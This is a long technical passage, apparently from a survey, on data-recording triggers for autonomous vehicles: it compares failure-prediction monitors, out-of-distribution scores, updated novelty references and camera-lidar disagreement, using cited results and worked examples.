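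The stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues include a case in which the detectors agreed on the wrong answer. In clear weather, with the sign's colour, contrast and texture altered, the average probability of a stop sign was around 0.65 at first, and the detectors differed widely. About 3 metres further on, the average had dropped to about 0.15 and the spread had narrowed, because the detectors now agreed that there was probably no stop sign. A trigger with a buffer might still have recorded this approach, since the spread was wide a moment earlier. If all five detectors had missed the sign from the start, there would have been no disagreement to detect. The test counted any probability below 0.2 as zero, so five detections below that threshold would have produced a spread of exactly zero.

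### Predicting missed objects

An object detector assigns probabilities only to the boxes it draws around objects. If it misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and therefore no probability for that pedestrian. The boxes around everything else may all have high probabilities.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, ran a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In 15% of frames, the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A score based on the detector's highest confidence was worse than random guessing at identifying these frames, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.436. They suggest that this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to get a high score.

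Their own monitor uses the detector's internal signals instead. It summarises each of several hundred channels with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network looks for patterns in them across four successive frames. They trained the network on frames where they knew whether the detector had missed something. The area under the curve rose to 0.704, and the network runs in 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

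That is still far from a usable trigger. Set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the best version also flags 75.9% of the frames without one. Set to catch half of them, it flags 23.9% of the frames without a miss, so about 27% of the frames it flags contain one, compared with 15% of frames picked at random. At the dataset's two frames a second, this second setting would wrongly flag about 1,460 frames an hour, before the recorder merged neighbouring ones.

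With cameras, results depend heavily on the detector and the dataset. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a monitor that combines signals from four depths of the detector's network and learns how much weight to give each. For one detector, the monitor's area under the curve was 0.842 on KITTI, a set of German street scenes, compared with 0.735 for a monitor that used only the confidence scores. On the larger and more varied BDD100K dataset, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.701 to 0.716.

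With another detector on BDD100K, their monitor overlooked 13% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, while the confidence-based one overlooked 42%. The published figures imply that precision fell from about 95% to 89%. Precision can be that high because the detector probably missed something in most frames of this test. One missed distant car is enough for a frame to count, so a recorder with this trigger would collect many small, familiar vehicles. A few false alarms on KITTI were useful, though, because the detector had correctly found distant cars and a bicycle that the dataset's labellers had left out.

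*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor for cases where YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, misses people. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. It turns each set of signals into a list of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training aligns the lists when YOLOv8 found everyone in the image and separates them when it missed someone. Two random lists of that length are almost always close to a right angle, so a meaningless input should normally give a low cosine and set off the alarm.

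On 2,693 everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. Among the photographs that the monitor accepted at a 5% false-positive rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5%. Both figures are the detector's recall, not the monitor's. The accepted images contain far fewer overlooked people, and a recorder would keep the rejected ones. The monitor's area under the curve was 0.929, compared with 0.704 for the lidar monitor and between 0.716 and 0.912 for the monitor by Keser and Knoll. These results come from different images, detectors and kinds of missed object, so they don't show which method is best.

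The monitor did less well in unfamiliar conditions. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image. In its results, however, the average over six such kinds, including cartoons and sketches, is 34.2%, up from 29.1% without the monitor. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor would also produce 18 false triggers an hour, as in the earlier example.

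Running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable computation, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames to reduce it. All three monitors also need labelled examples of misses for training. They learn what past failures looked like inside the detector, and a failure with a new cause may look different.

### From pixels to one score for the scene

A segmentation model classifies every pixel and so produces an uncertainty value for each one, but a trigger needs one number. The usual choice is the average, which can hide a small object. If an image of a million pixels has an uncertainty of 0.9 in a strange object of 50 by 50 pixels and 0.05 everywhere else, the average is 0.052. A slightly hazy image with 0.06 everywhere and nothing unusual in it would score higher.

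*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr et al., 2026) compares ways of combining a model's per-pixel uncertainty values in ten tests, most of them on medical or microscope images. In six of the ten, the average was close to random guessing at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. It was competitive with the other methods in the one test with street scenes, where the model had learned from video-game images and the unfamiliar images were real photographs. Switching from game images to photographs changes the whole picture and so raises the average, which a crate on an otherwise normal road would not do.

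One alternative is to slide a small window over the image and keep the highest window average. In the example, this gives 0.9 for the strange object and 0.06 for the haze. However, one flickering reflection is enough to fire the trigger. Another method averages only the pixels above a limit, but Guarino and colleagues point out that this score can fall when uncertainty rises. If the limit is 0.5 and a second patch of the same size rises from 0.05 to 0.6, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.75.

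Averaging the model's uncertainty within each predicted class and then across classes was among the best methods for finding unfamiliar images. It works well for a small object only if the model gives the object a class of its own. If the model labels a 2,500-pixel crate as road, the crate is averaged with several hundred thousand other pixels and barely changes the score. The other leading method learns which combinations of several such scores are normal and triggers on unusual ones, but it needs a large and representative set of ordinary images.

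Adding up the values instead of averaging them creates a different bias. *ValUES* (2024) found that the sum grew with object size in lung scans. On a road, a large familiar truck could outscore a small unfamiliar animal. If a detector scores each box separately, using the highest score avoids this bias but favours busy streets. If each of 30 familiar objects has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, at least one will cross it in 26% of frames.

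Averaging over time can hide an object as well. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a baseline that ranks stored clips by the average entropy of the model's planned paths over all frames. If an animal crosses the road for one second of a 20-second clip and raises the entropy from 0.3 to 1.5, the clip's average is only 0.36, which is lower than a clip with a steady entropy of 0.4. An on-board trigger can avoid this by averaging over windows of about one second and keeping the highest average. This still smooths out most single-frame flickers.

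## How well do out-of-distribution scores pick out new conditions?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures distance from the training data, so it can be high even when the model is confident. In published tests, these scores detect night, snow and foreign cities very well but light fog poorly. How well they detect strange objects on the road varies widely between benchmarks.

### Four common scores

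Most out-of-distribution (OOD) scores use features instead of raw pixels. The features are a list of numbers, *z*, that a network computes from each image, and similar scenes should get similar numbers. Engineers run the training images through the network once and keep a summary of their features, called the reference.

For the Mahalanobis distance, the reference is the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance of a new input is

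*d*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance, *d*², is the sum of the squared offsets from the mean, with each offset first divided by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose an image is 3 units from the mean on one feature and 4 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then *d*² = (3/1)² + (4/2)² = 13. If both features are Gaussian, 99% of ordinary images score below 9.21, so a trigger with that limit would fire on this image.

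At that limit, 1% of ordinary images still fire the trigger. Reducing the false-positive rate to the 0.005% required in the earlier example would mean raising the limit to 19.8, and the trigger would then miss this image.

The squared distance depends strongly on the correlation between the two features. If they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8, the distance is 9.4 for the same offsets. With a correlation of −0.8, the same offsets give 62.8, because the training data contains almost no images in which both features are high.

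A single mean works badly when the training data forms separate groups. If half the images show day and half show night, the mean lies between the two groups, and a strange image that falls into the gap gets a low score. The distance to the *k*-th nearest training example avoids this:

*s* = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

Here *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest of the stored training features. With *k* = 1, one odd training image is enough to make similar images look familiar, while *k* = 50 requires fifty such images. But this score needs more memory than one that stores only a mean and a covariance matrix. With 1,000 features per image and two bytes per number, a million training images take up 2 gigabytes, compared with about 2 megabytes for the mean and covariance matrix.

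Energy needs no stored training data. It uses the classifier's logits, written *ℓ*ⱼ here:

*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*ℓ*ⱼ)

High energy means no class fits the image well. Logits of 12 and 10 give an energy of −12.1, and logits of 2 and 0 give −2.1, although the more likely class has a probability of 0.88 in both cases. Energy can therefore reveal a weak match that the probabilities don't show. However, logits can also grow as an input moves far from the training data, which lowers the energy and makes the input look familiar.

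The fourth score, reconstruction error, comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. For *n* pixel values *x*ᵢ and rebuilt values *x̂*ᵢ, the error is

*e* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

But some familiar images, such as a street full of leaves and shop signs, are hard to rebuild, while thick fog is easy to rebuild because it has little detail. In *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022) compared an autoencoder with a score based on the angle between an image's features and the average direction of the training features. They trained both on 12,454 clear daytime images from US roads. For rain, the area under the ROC curve was 0.612 for the autoencoder and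 0.757 for the feature score. The gap was smaller for dusk and dawn (0.640 and 0.690) and for night (0.780 and 0.804). Wrong weather labels on some images probably lowered all these figures.

### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Night, snow or dirt on the lens changes the appearance of the whole image, while the objects in it stay familiar. Researchers call this covariate shift, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the probability of each label for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. In semantic shift, an unknown object changes the content of one part of an otherwise familiar scene.

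Whether a score detects a widespread change, such as snow, or a small object, such as a crate, depends more on the part of the image it covers than on its formula. A score for the whole image usually averages the features over all positions. Snow changes the features almost everywhere and so shifts the average, but a small crate barely affects it. To find the crate, the computer has to calculate a Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance or energy for each pixel or each detected object. Reconstruction error can detect either kind of change, because the computer can average it over the image or map it pixel by pixel.

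Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, added white boxes to road images to test how the size of an anomaly affects its detection. Their whole-image score could not reliably detect boxes covering less than about 0.7% of the image, but detected every box covering more than about 12%. A small spot of dirt on the lens could therefore go unnoticed even if it hides a distant pedestrian.

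A whole-image score can sometimes indirectly detect specific content, such as pedestrians. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a score on images without pedestrians and tested it on images with and without them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.726, and rose to 0.792 when the input also included neighbouring frames and the driver's actions. But pedestrians are more common on some streets than on others, so the score may have responded partly to the type of street.

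The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix was a familiar object in an unusual position. Schmidt and colleagues argue that such a case counts as new only if the model treats objects differently depending on where they are. A score calculated on a crop of the pickup might be no higher than the score for an ordinary pickup seen from the front. The tow truck, the angle and the direction of travel would make it unusual, and a crop could leave out all three.

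### Results for weather, cities and cameras

Schmidt and colleagues trained their models on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes in good weather. They then tested several whole-image scores on five sets of images with a different appearance. Of the two scores that use averaged features, one measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image, and the other fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training features. For comparison, they also averaged the pixel-by-pixel uncertainty of U3HS, a segmentation model designed to find unknown objects.

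The table gives the share of ordinary images that each score flags when its threshold catches 95% of the changed ones.

| Test images | Gaussian mixture | 50th nearest neighbour | Average uncertainty (U3HS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Indian roads | 0.8% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| Another German dataset (A2D2) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 97.5% |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 4.5% | 5.4% | 97.1% |
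| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 64.1% | 62.0% | 95.1% |

The two feature scores did equally well, so an engineer could use the mixture where memory is limited. Average uncertainty did worse than random guessing on most of the sets. On Indian roads its area under the ROC curve was 0.095, so U3HS usually assigned lower uncertainty to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

The first three rows probably overstate how well the feature scores would work on a vehicle. Those images came from other cameras, and a difference in colour or sharpness may be enough to separate them from Cityscapes. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the different cameras explain why artificial rain was harder to detect. A car's camera stays the same when the weather changes, so the last two rows are closer to a recorder's task, even though their rain and fog are artificial.

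The poor result for fog comes mainly from light fog. When visibility was about 600 metres, the mixture had to flag 84% of clear images to catch 95% of the foggy ones. This fell to 45% at about 300 metres and 7% at 150 metres. Light fog also affected perception less. P2F, a second segmentation model, scored 75.8, 73.6 and 68.5 at the three densities, on a scale where 100 means every predicted region matches the true one. The out-of-distribution scores were therefore best at detecting the fog that affected perception most, although three densities are too few to establish a general rule.

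The result at 150 metres did not hold on other streets. Schmidt and colleagues added the same fog to Lost and Found, a set of road images with small obstacles such as lost cargo. When set to catch 95% of the foggy images, the mixture also flagged 48% of the clear ones, compared with 7% on Cityscapes. A developer should therefore set the threshold using ordinary drives from the roads where the fleet operates.

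Fog can also make a content score worse. When set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in Lost and Found, U3HS wrongly flagged 26% of the ordinary pixels in clear weather and 41% to 45% in fog. P2F wrongly flagged 15% to 18% in both conditions.

### Results for unknown objects on the road

Benchmarks for unknown objects usually score every pixel. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) describe a detector that estimates how much more likely a pixel's features are to come from an unknown object than from a known one:

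*LR*(*z*) = *p*_out(*z*) / *p*_in(*z*)

Because nobody has examples of every unknown object, Hölle and colleagues cut objects out of everyday photographs, pasted them into Cityscapes scenes and trained a small network to tell the pasted pixels from the rest. Each pixel's score is the ratio *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the network's probability that the pixel was pasted. A standard network gives extreme probabilities even to features unlike any in its training, so theirs also estimates how much evidence supports each answer and moves the ratio towards 1 when there is little. On a benchmark of lost cargo, this reduced the share of ordinary pixels flagged at 95% recall from 6.6% to 1.2%.

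The table shows results that Hölle and colleagues collected for five detectors. The first number in each cell is average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve and often determines the ranking. The second is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. Both are percentages of pixels.

| Detector | Anomaly Track | Road Anomaly | Obstacle Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 85.5 / 7.4 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
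| Hölle and colleagues | 94.2 / 5.8 | 93.0 / 4.8 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| Maximized Entropy | 85.5 / 15.0 | – | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| NFlowJS | 56.9 / 34.7 | – | 85.6 / 50.4 |

On the Obstacle Track, which contains small objects on the road surface, NFlowJS ranks just above Maximized Entropy by average precision. But when set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, NFlowJS flags half of all ordinary pixels, while Maximized Entropy flags fewer than 1%. A developer who tested only on Road Anomaly would choose PixOOD, which has the best result there. PixOOD would be unusable on the Anomaly Track, even though both benchmarks contain animals and unusual vehicles.

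Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average false-positive rate, 2.5% over five benchmarks. They list UNO's average as 3.52%, but the four rates they give for it average 2.4%. UNO also had more training data, and the two averages cover different benchmarks, so neither detector is clearly better.

Results from 2026 are in the same range. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.987 on Fishyscapes Static, a benchmark of objects inserted into street scenes. Its false-positive rate of 2.3% is higher than the 0.5% that Hölle and colleagues reached there a year earlier. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% for large anomalies, using a method that needs no retraining. It describes these results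 as a close match for an older detector, Maskomaly, but Hölle and colleagues list Maskomaly's false-positive rate as 6.9% on the Anomaly Track. The two papers evidently didn't measure the same thing, so a difference of a few points between papers means little.

None of these rates can be converted into false triggers per hour, because whether the trigger fires depends on how the false-positive pixels are grouped. In an image of 2 million pixels, a false-positive rate of 0.19% is 3,800 pixels, which would fire the trigger if they formed one patch of about 60 by 60 pixels, but would all be removed by a rule that ignores small specks if they were scattered. The benchmarks also consist of images chosen for their strange objects rather than samples of ordinary driving.

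Most of these detectors were trained on Cityscapes, so in a test on images from another country they may respond to the unfamiliar surroundings as well as to the unknown object. *SAFe* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, ISSU, which comes with its own training set. Researchers can train a detector on each dataset, test both versions on the same ISSU images, and see how much the change of surroundings affects the results.

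Some false positives in these benchmarks would be useful to a recorder. Hölle and colleagues note that earlier detectors often confuse rare known classes, such as bicycles, with unknown objects. This counts as an error in the benchmark because the class has a label. But a kind of vehicle with only a few training examples is a novel condition as defined here.

### Does distance from the training data mean danger?

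A high OOD score is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. In the tests by Guérin and colleagues described earlier, a classifier correctly labelled a heavily brightened photograph of a cat but mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog. Hodge and colleagues explain how a traffic-sign detector can make errors on familiar inputs. Developers tune training for the best overall result, so the detector may never learn one particular sign, even though it was in the training data. The OOD score would not be expected to rise for that sign, because the sign is not new.

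In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) compared two models trained differently for the same task and found systematic failures, most often in situations that seemed normal. A trigger based only on distance from the training data would probably miss many of these failures.

Distance and error are somewhat related, as the fog results suggest. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 729 clear daytime images and plotted its error on other images against each image's novelty score. The error generally rose with the score but varied widely, which they attribute partly to the network performing better on some new images than on others. Their data was divided into day and night, so much of the trend may reflect the difference between the two.

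These findings are a strong reason not to use an OOD score to decide when a car should slow down or hand over control. They matter less for a recorder meant to find new conditions. Suppose the first snow of the year fires the trigger and the car detects every pedestrian correctly. Engineers still learn that the fleet now drives in snow, and they get new test data. They may also discover that the model works in light snow but fails once snow covers the kerb. If they had recorded only errors, they would have no successful cases to compare with the failures.

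The objection does affect how many such clips are worth keeping. When the model handles a chequered car correctly, one recording is useful, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. Fifty recordings of a repeated error, however, may help engineers find its cause.

### Fixed and updated references

A trigger with a fixed reference fires on the fiftieth snowy drive just as it did on the first. Suppose ordinary 10-second windows have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on one feature, and snowy windows centre on 6 with the same spread. The trigger fires when the squared distance from the ordinary mean exceeds 9, and a typical snowy window has a squared distance of 36. If the car drives for 40 hours in snow over the winter, nearly all of the 14,400 windows will fire the trigger, and at 10 gigabytes each they would take up about 144 terabytes.

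Fixed references also go out of date. The 2026 paper by Reis and colleagues cites the international standard ISO 8800 on how datasets age as traffic changes, for example when new kinds of small electric vehicle appear. If electric scooters were rare when engineers built the reference, the trigger would keep firing on them after they became common.

An updated reference adds new data as the car drives. In the snow example, suppose the reference starts with 1,000 ordinary windows and gives each new window equal weight. After 79 snowy windows, or 13 minutes, the mean has moved to 0.44 and the standard deviation has grown to 1.86. A typical snowy window now scores just under 9, so the trigger stops firing.

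The wider spread also makes the trigger miss some conditions unrelated to snow. A new condition with a value of −4 would have scored 16 and fired the trigger before the snowfall, but it scores only 5.7 afterwards. Fitting separate distributions to snowy and ordinary driving would avoid this, as would scoring by distance to individual stored examples.

A reference can also forget. *ARGUS* (2026), a design for networks of vehicles, compares the features of the current scene, φ(*t*), with a running average of the vehicle's own past scenes:

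average(*t*) = 0.95 × average(*t* − 1) + 0.05 × φ(*t*)

The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the current features and a running average, in which the latest 14 observations carry just over half the weight. A trigger based on this score would stop firing soon after snow began but fire again at the next snowfall. It would also tend to fire whenever the car entered a tunnel, however often the car had driven through that tunnel before. *ARGUS* uses the score, together with the quality of the radio link, to decide how much data to transmit. The score suits that purpose but is a poor measure of what the fleet has already recorded.

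### A novelty score that learns from each recording

In *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording*, Reis, Ransiek and colleagues (2025) compare individual objects with a reference that they update during recording. They crop each object from the image, resize it to 64 by 64 pixels, and use a pretrained network to turn the crop into 2,560 features. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the objects recorded so far. If the score exceeds a threshold, the recorder keeps the image and adds the object to the reference. They call this a dynamic mean shift because it uses the object's offset from the mean of the recorded objects, and each recording updates that mean.

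The recorder does not have to store the old objects. If it has recorded *N* objects with mean μ_N and adds *K* more with mean μ_K, the new mean is

μ = (*N*μ_N + *K*μ_K) / (*N* + *K*)

Running sums update the covariance in a similar way. The time per image therefore stays the same as the car records more, while a nearest-neighbour search would get slower.

On a desktop computer with a graphics card, scoring 64 objects took about 14 milliseconds and updating the reference took about 18. Reis and colleagues report that this gives a worst-case speed of 32 frames a second. That speed holds only for small crops. With crops of 256 by 256 pixels, one update took almost nine seconds, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features.

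For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the average squared distance equals the number of features, so an ordinary object with 2,560 features would score about 2,560. This helps explain why the tested thresholds, from 2,500 to 30,000, are so much higher than the 9.21 in the two-feature example.

One test of the method used 8,164 pictures of German traffic signs, with the whole set copied up to 16 times and shuffled to imitate repetitive driving. In one run, the method kept all of the first 78 images. By image 8,743 it had begun to discard more than it kept, and from image 52,984 onward it discarded everything. Almost every picture must have appeared several times by then, so it was right to discard them. A harder test would introduce a new kind of sign at that point, to check whether the trigger still fires after so many updates.

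The researchers also trained a small sign classifier on the selected images. With no duplicates in the data, discarding 10% of the images raised its test accuracy from 42% to 44%. With eight copies of each image, accuracy held steady or improved even after the filter discarded more than 90% of the data. Random selections of the same size gave less consistent results. However, the classifier got most signs wrong, so its accuracy is a weak measure of the value of good data.

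Stricter filtering also made the selection more even. In the full set, the most common sign had about 13 times as many pictures as the rarest. After the filter had discarded 99.5% of the data, it had about 6 times as many. But when the filter discarded too much, the classifier's accuracy collapsed. The experiment measured how useful the recordings were as training data, not how many novel conditions the trigger would miss on the road.

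### Recording towards a target

The novelty score has no target for the finished dataset. Reis and colleagues add one in their 2026 paper, which describes recording as a closed loop, like a thermostat that compares the room's temperature with a setting. At each time step *k*, the computer goes through the following calculation:

1. It turns the new data *x*[*k*] into features, *z*[*k*] = φ(*x*[*k*]).
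2. It calculates the value of the new data from the current estimate of the dataset, θ̂, and the target, θ\*: ψ[*k*] = *V*(θ̂[*k* − 1], θ\*, *z*[*k*]).
3. It decides whether to record, *u*[*k*] = *F*(ψ[*k*]), where 1 means yes and 0 means no.
4. It updates the estimate, θ̂[*k*] = *E*(θ̂[*k* − 1], *z*[*k*]), and adds the data to the dataset if *u*[*k*] is 1.

Suppose engineers want 10% of the recordings to show snow, and so far 2% do. A snowy clip then has a high value, which falls as the share approaches 10%. If snow becomes too common in the dataset, clips of dry roads can regain value. An ordinary out-of-distribution score with a fixed reference could not reflect either of these changes in value.

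In the fourth step, the paper says that each recording decision must update the estimate, but its equation uses every input, whether or not the recorder keeps it. If the disk is full during an hour of snow, the estimate will show plenty of snow even though the dataset contains none. A recorder should therefore update the estimate only from clips it has stored.

Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, tested an implementation that also learns from every input. It describes the data seen so far with one Gaussian distribution and turns the squared Mahalanobis distance into a probability of recording. They tried two rules. After a warm-up period, the first gives

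ψ = 1 − exp(−*d*²/2)

The second aims for an even spread of data within a limit *r*²:

ψ = exp((*d*² − *r*²)/2) if *d*² ≤ *r*², and 0 otherwise

With the first rule, an input with a squared distance of 1 has a 39% chance of being recorded, and the earlier input with a squared distance of 13 has a 99.8% chance. With the second rule and a limit of 9.21, the chances are 1.6% and zero. The second rule discards the inputs that a search for new conditions needs. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard informative data.

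In a test with 6,000 artificial points, the first rule kept 3,353 and the second kept 877. The second came closer to an even spread, so a developer who judged the rules by evenness alone would choose the second, which is the wrong rule for finding novel conditions.

The researchers then applied the first rule to 1,356 images from a 20-minute drive, using the number of vehicles in each image as the only feature. The rule kept 817 images, 39.8% fewer than the full set. The counts of images with few, some or many vehicles also became more even. Their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell 25.9%, from 0.73 to 0.541. Images with more than 17 vehicles remained scarce because a recorder can only keep scenes the car encounters.

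These numbers show that feedback can reduce repetition, but 817 images in 20 minutes is still about 41 a minute. Using a single feature is also a severe limit, because a street with five vehicles would have the same value whether or not one of them was being towed backwards.

### Hazards that become familiar

Adding new recordings to the reference data can stop a trigger from firing on a hazard that the model still gets wrong. For example, a fleet may often meet pickups being towed backwards, and its software may mispredict their motion every time. Each recording lowers the out-of-distribution score of the next encounter. After enough recordings, the trigger stops firing, even if nobody has reviewed the clips or changed the software.

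Gradual changes are worse because the trigger may never fire. If dirt builds up on a lens over several weeks, each day's images differ only slightly from the previous day's, and the reference shifts with them. A trigger with a fixed reference would eventually fire.

Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping two references. A fixed reference describes the current model's training data, and engineers replace it only when they retrain the model. This rule fits the view of Schmidt and colleagues, and of Bogdoll, that a condition stops being an anomaly once it is part of the training data. An updated reference describes what the fleet has already recorded. If an input is far from both references, the vehicle saves the full sensor data. If it is far from the training data but similar to existing recordings, the vehicle saves only the time, place and score. At 16 bytes per entry, the 14,400 snowy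 windows in the example would take up about 230 kilobytes instead of 144 terabytes, and engineers could still see how often the fleet met snow.

The second reference works best if the whole fleet shares it. If each of 1,000 cars builds its own, the fleet will make about 79,000 recordings of snow in the example. The fleet could stop much sooner with a shared reference, but one car's recordings could then keep the trigger from firing for snow on all the others, including cars with a dirty lens or older software. The fleet should therefore keep recording a small random share of familiar inputs in full.

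Retraining can also hide a hazard if engineers replace the fixed reference automatically. Adding fifty clips of towed pickups to the training data makes towed pickups familiar but doesn't guarantee that the new model predicts their motion correctly. Engineers should test the model on clips held back from training, and leave the condition out of the new reference until the model passes.

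## What does disagreement between sensors, models and drivers reveal?

A disagreement trigger compares two judgements of the same scene and fires when they differ. It can expose an error that the model makes with full confidence, and it needs no summary of the training data. For example, if a camera model labels a crate as road, a lidar may still detect a solid object in the lane. But the comparison alone doesn't show which source is wrong, and the trigger doesn't fire when both make the same mistake.

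### Matching camera objects with lidar objects

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each list the objects around a car ten times a second. The computer compares the lists in five steps:

1. It aligns them in time. A spinning lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to scan the whole scene, while a camera captures an image almost at once. The computer uses the speeds of the car and of each object to estimate where everything was at one common moment.
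2. It aligns them in space, using the measured position and angle of each sensor on the car.
3. It matches objects whose boxes overlap enough when viewed from above. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0.
4. It scores the objects left without a match. If only the lidar detector finds a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, the score might rise by that detector's confidence, say 0.8. A parked car far off to the side might add a tenth as much.
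5. It fires the trigger only if the score stays high for several frames.

The last step, the persistence rule, removes many false triggers. If ordinary errors leave an object unmatched in 2% of frames, a trigger without this rule would fire falsely on 720 frames an hour. Requiring three unmatched frames in a row would cut this to about one false trigger every three and a half hours if the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames often contain the same error, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The rule would also miss a child who is visible between parked cars for only two frames.

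Radar gives a rougher outline of an object than lidar but directly measures how fast it is approaching or receding. A trigger that uses radar can therefore match objects by position and compare their speeds.

Some false triggers come from the geometry of the comparison. If two identical boxes of width *w* are out of line by a distance *s*, then

IoU = (*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*)

A camera that has twisted by half a degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 0.44 metres. This reduces the IoU to 0.16 for a pedestrian's box 0.6 metres wide, which is too low for a match if the limit is 0.3, but only to 0.61 for a car 1.8 metres wide, which still matches. Calibration drift therefore produces false triggers mainly on small, distant objects.

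Delay mainly affects fast objects. With an uncorrected delay of 0.1 seconds, an oncoming car at 30 metres a second appears 3 metres out of place. If its box is 4.5 metres long, its IoU is only 0.2. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second appears 15 centimetres out of place and still matches.

A persistence rule doesn't help with either problem, because the misalignment lasts. The computer can instead check the objects that do match. If most are offset in the same direction, the calibration has probably drifted, and maintenance would be more useful than another clip.

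Differing fields of view cause false triggers too. A lidar on the roof may detect objects behind a parked van that blocks the view of a camera behind the windscreen. The computer should compare only the areas that both sensors can observe, but those areas change with every obstacle.

### How often a camera and a lidar disagree

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often two detectors find the same objects. They ran the camera-only StreamPETR and the lidar-only TransFusion-L on 6,019 nuScenes frames containing 187,544 labelled objects. The nuScenes cars carry six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. An object counted as found if a detector's box overlapped the labelled box with an IoU above 0.3.

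The table gives the results as percentages of objects. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of misses that a disagreement trigger could expose. This is the number of objects that only one detector found, divided by the number that at least one detector missed.

| Objects | Both found | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Misses exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 50 |
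| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 52 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 51 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 | 48 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 | 42 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 | 45 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 | 82 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 63 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 50 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 | 28 |

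The detectors disagreed on 31% of all objects. An average frame has about 31 objects, so nearly ten per frame had no match. A trigger that fired on any unmatched object would record almost constantly.

Small objects were the most likely to appear only in the camera's list, because few laser beams hit them. Cones were almost six times as likely as trucks to do so. The share of objects that only the camera listed was highest at distances of 10 to 30 metres, where lidar points have thinned out but the image is still sharp enough to show small objects. The lidar detector found a larger share of objects than the camera detector, by 7 percentage points ahead of the car and 20 behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger behind the car because the rear camera has a wider lens.

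Combinations of conditions were more informative than any single condition. The paper's figures imply that about two-thirds of nearby cones with fewer than five lidar points were found only by the camera detector. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points.

A separate model could often predict which of the four outcomes an object would have from attributes such as its distance, direction, size and category. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69. Much of the disagreement is therefore routine, and a recorder should give it little weight. The recorder could score each disagreement by its rarity, as the original Smart Black Box did for events. If the score were −log₂ of the probability, a camera-only detection would score 2.6 for a cone and 5.1 for a truck.

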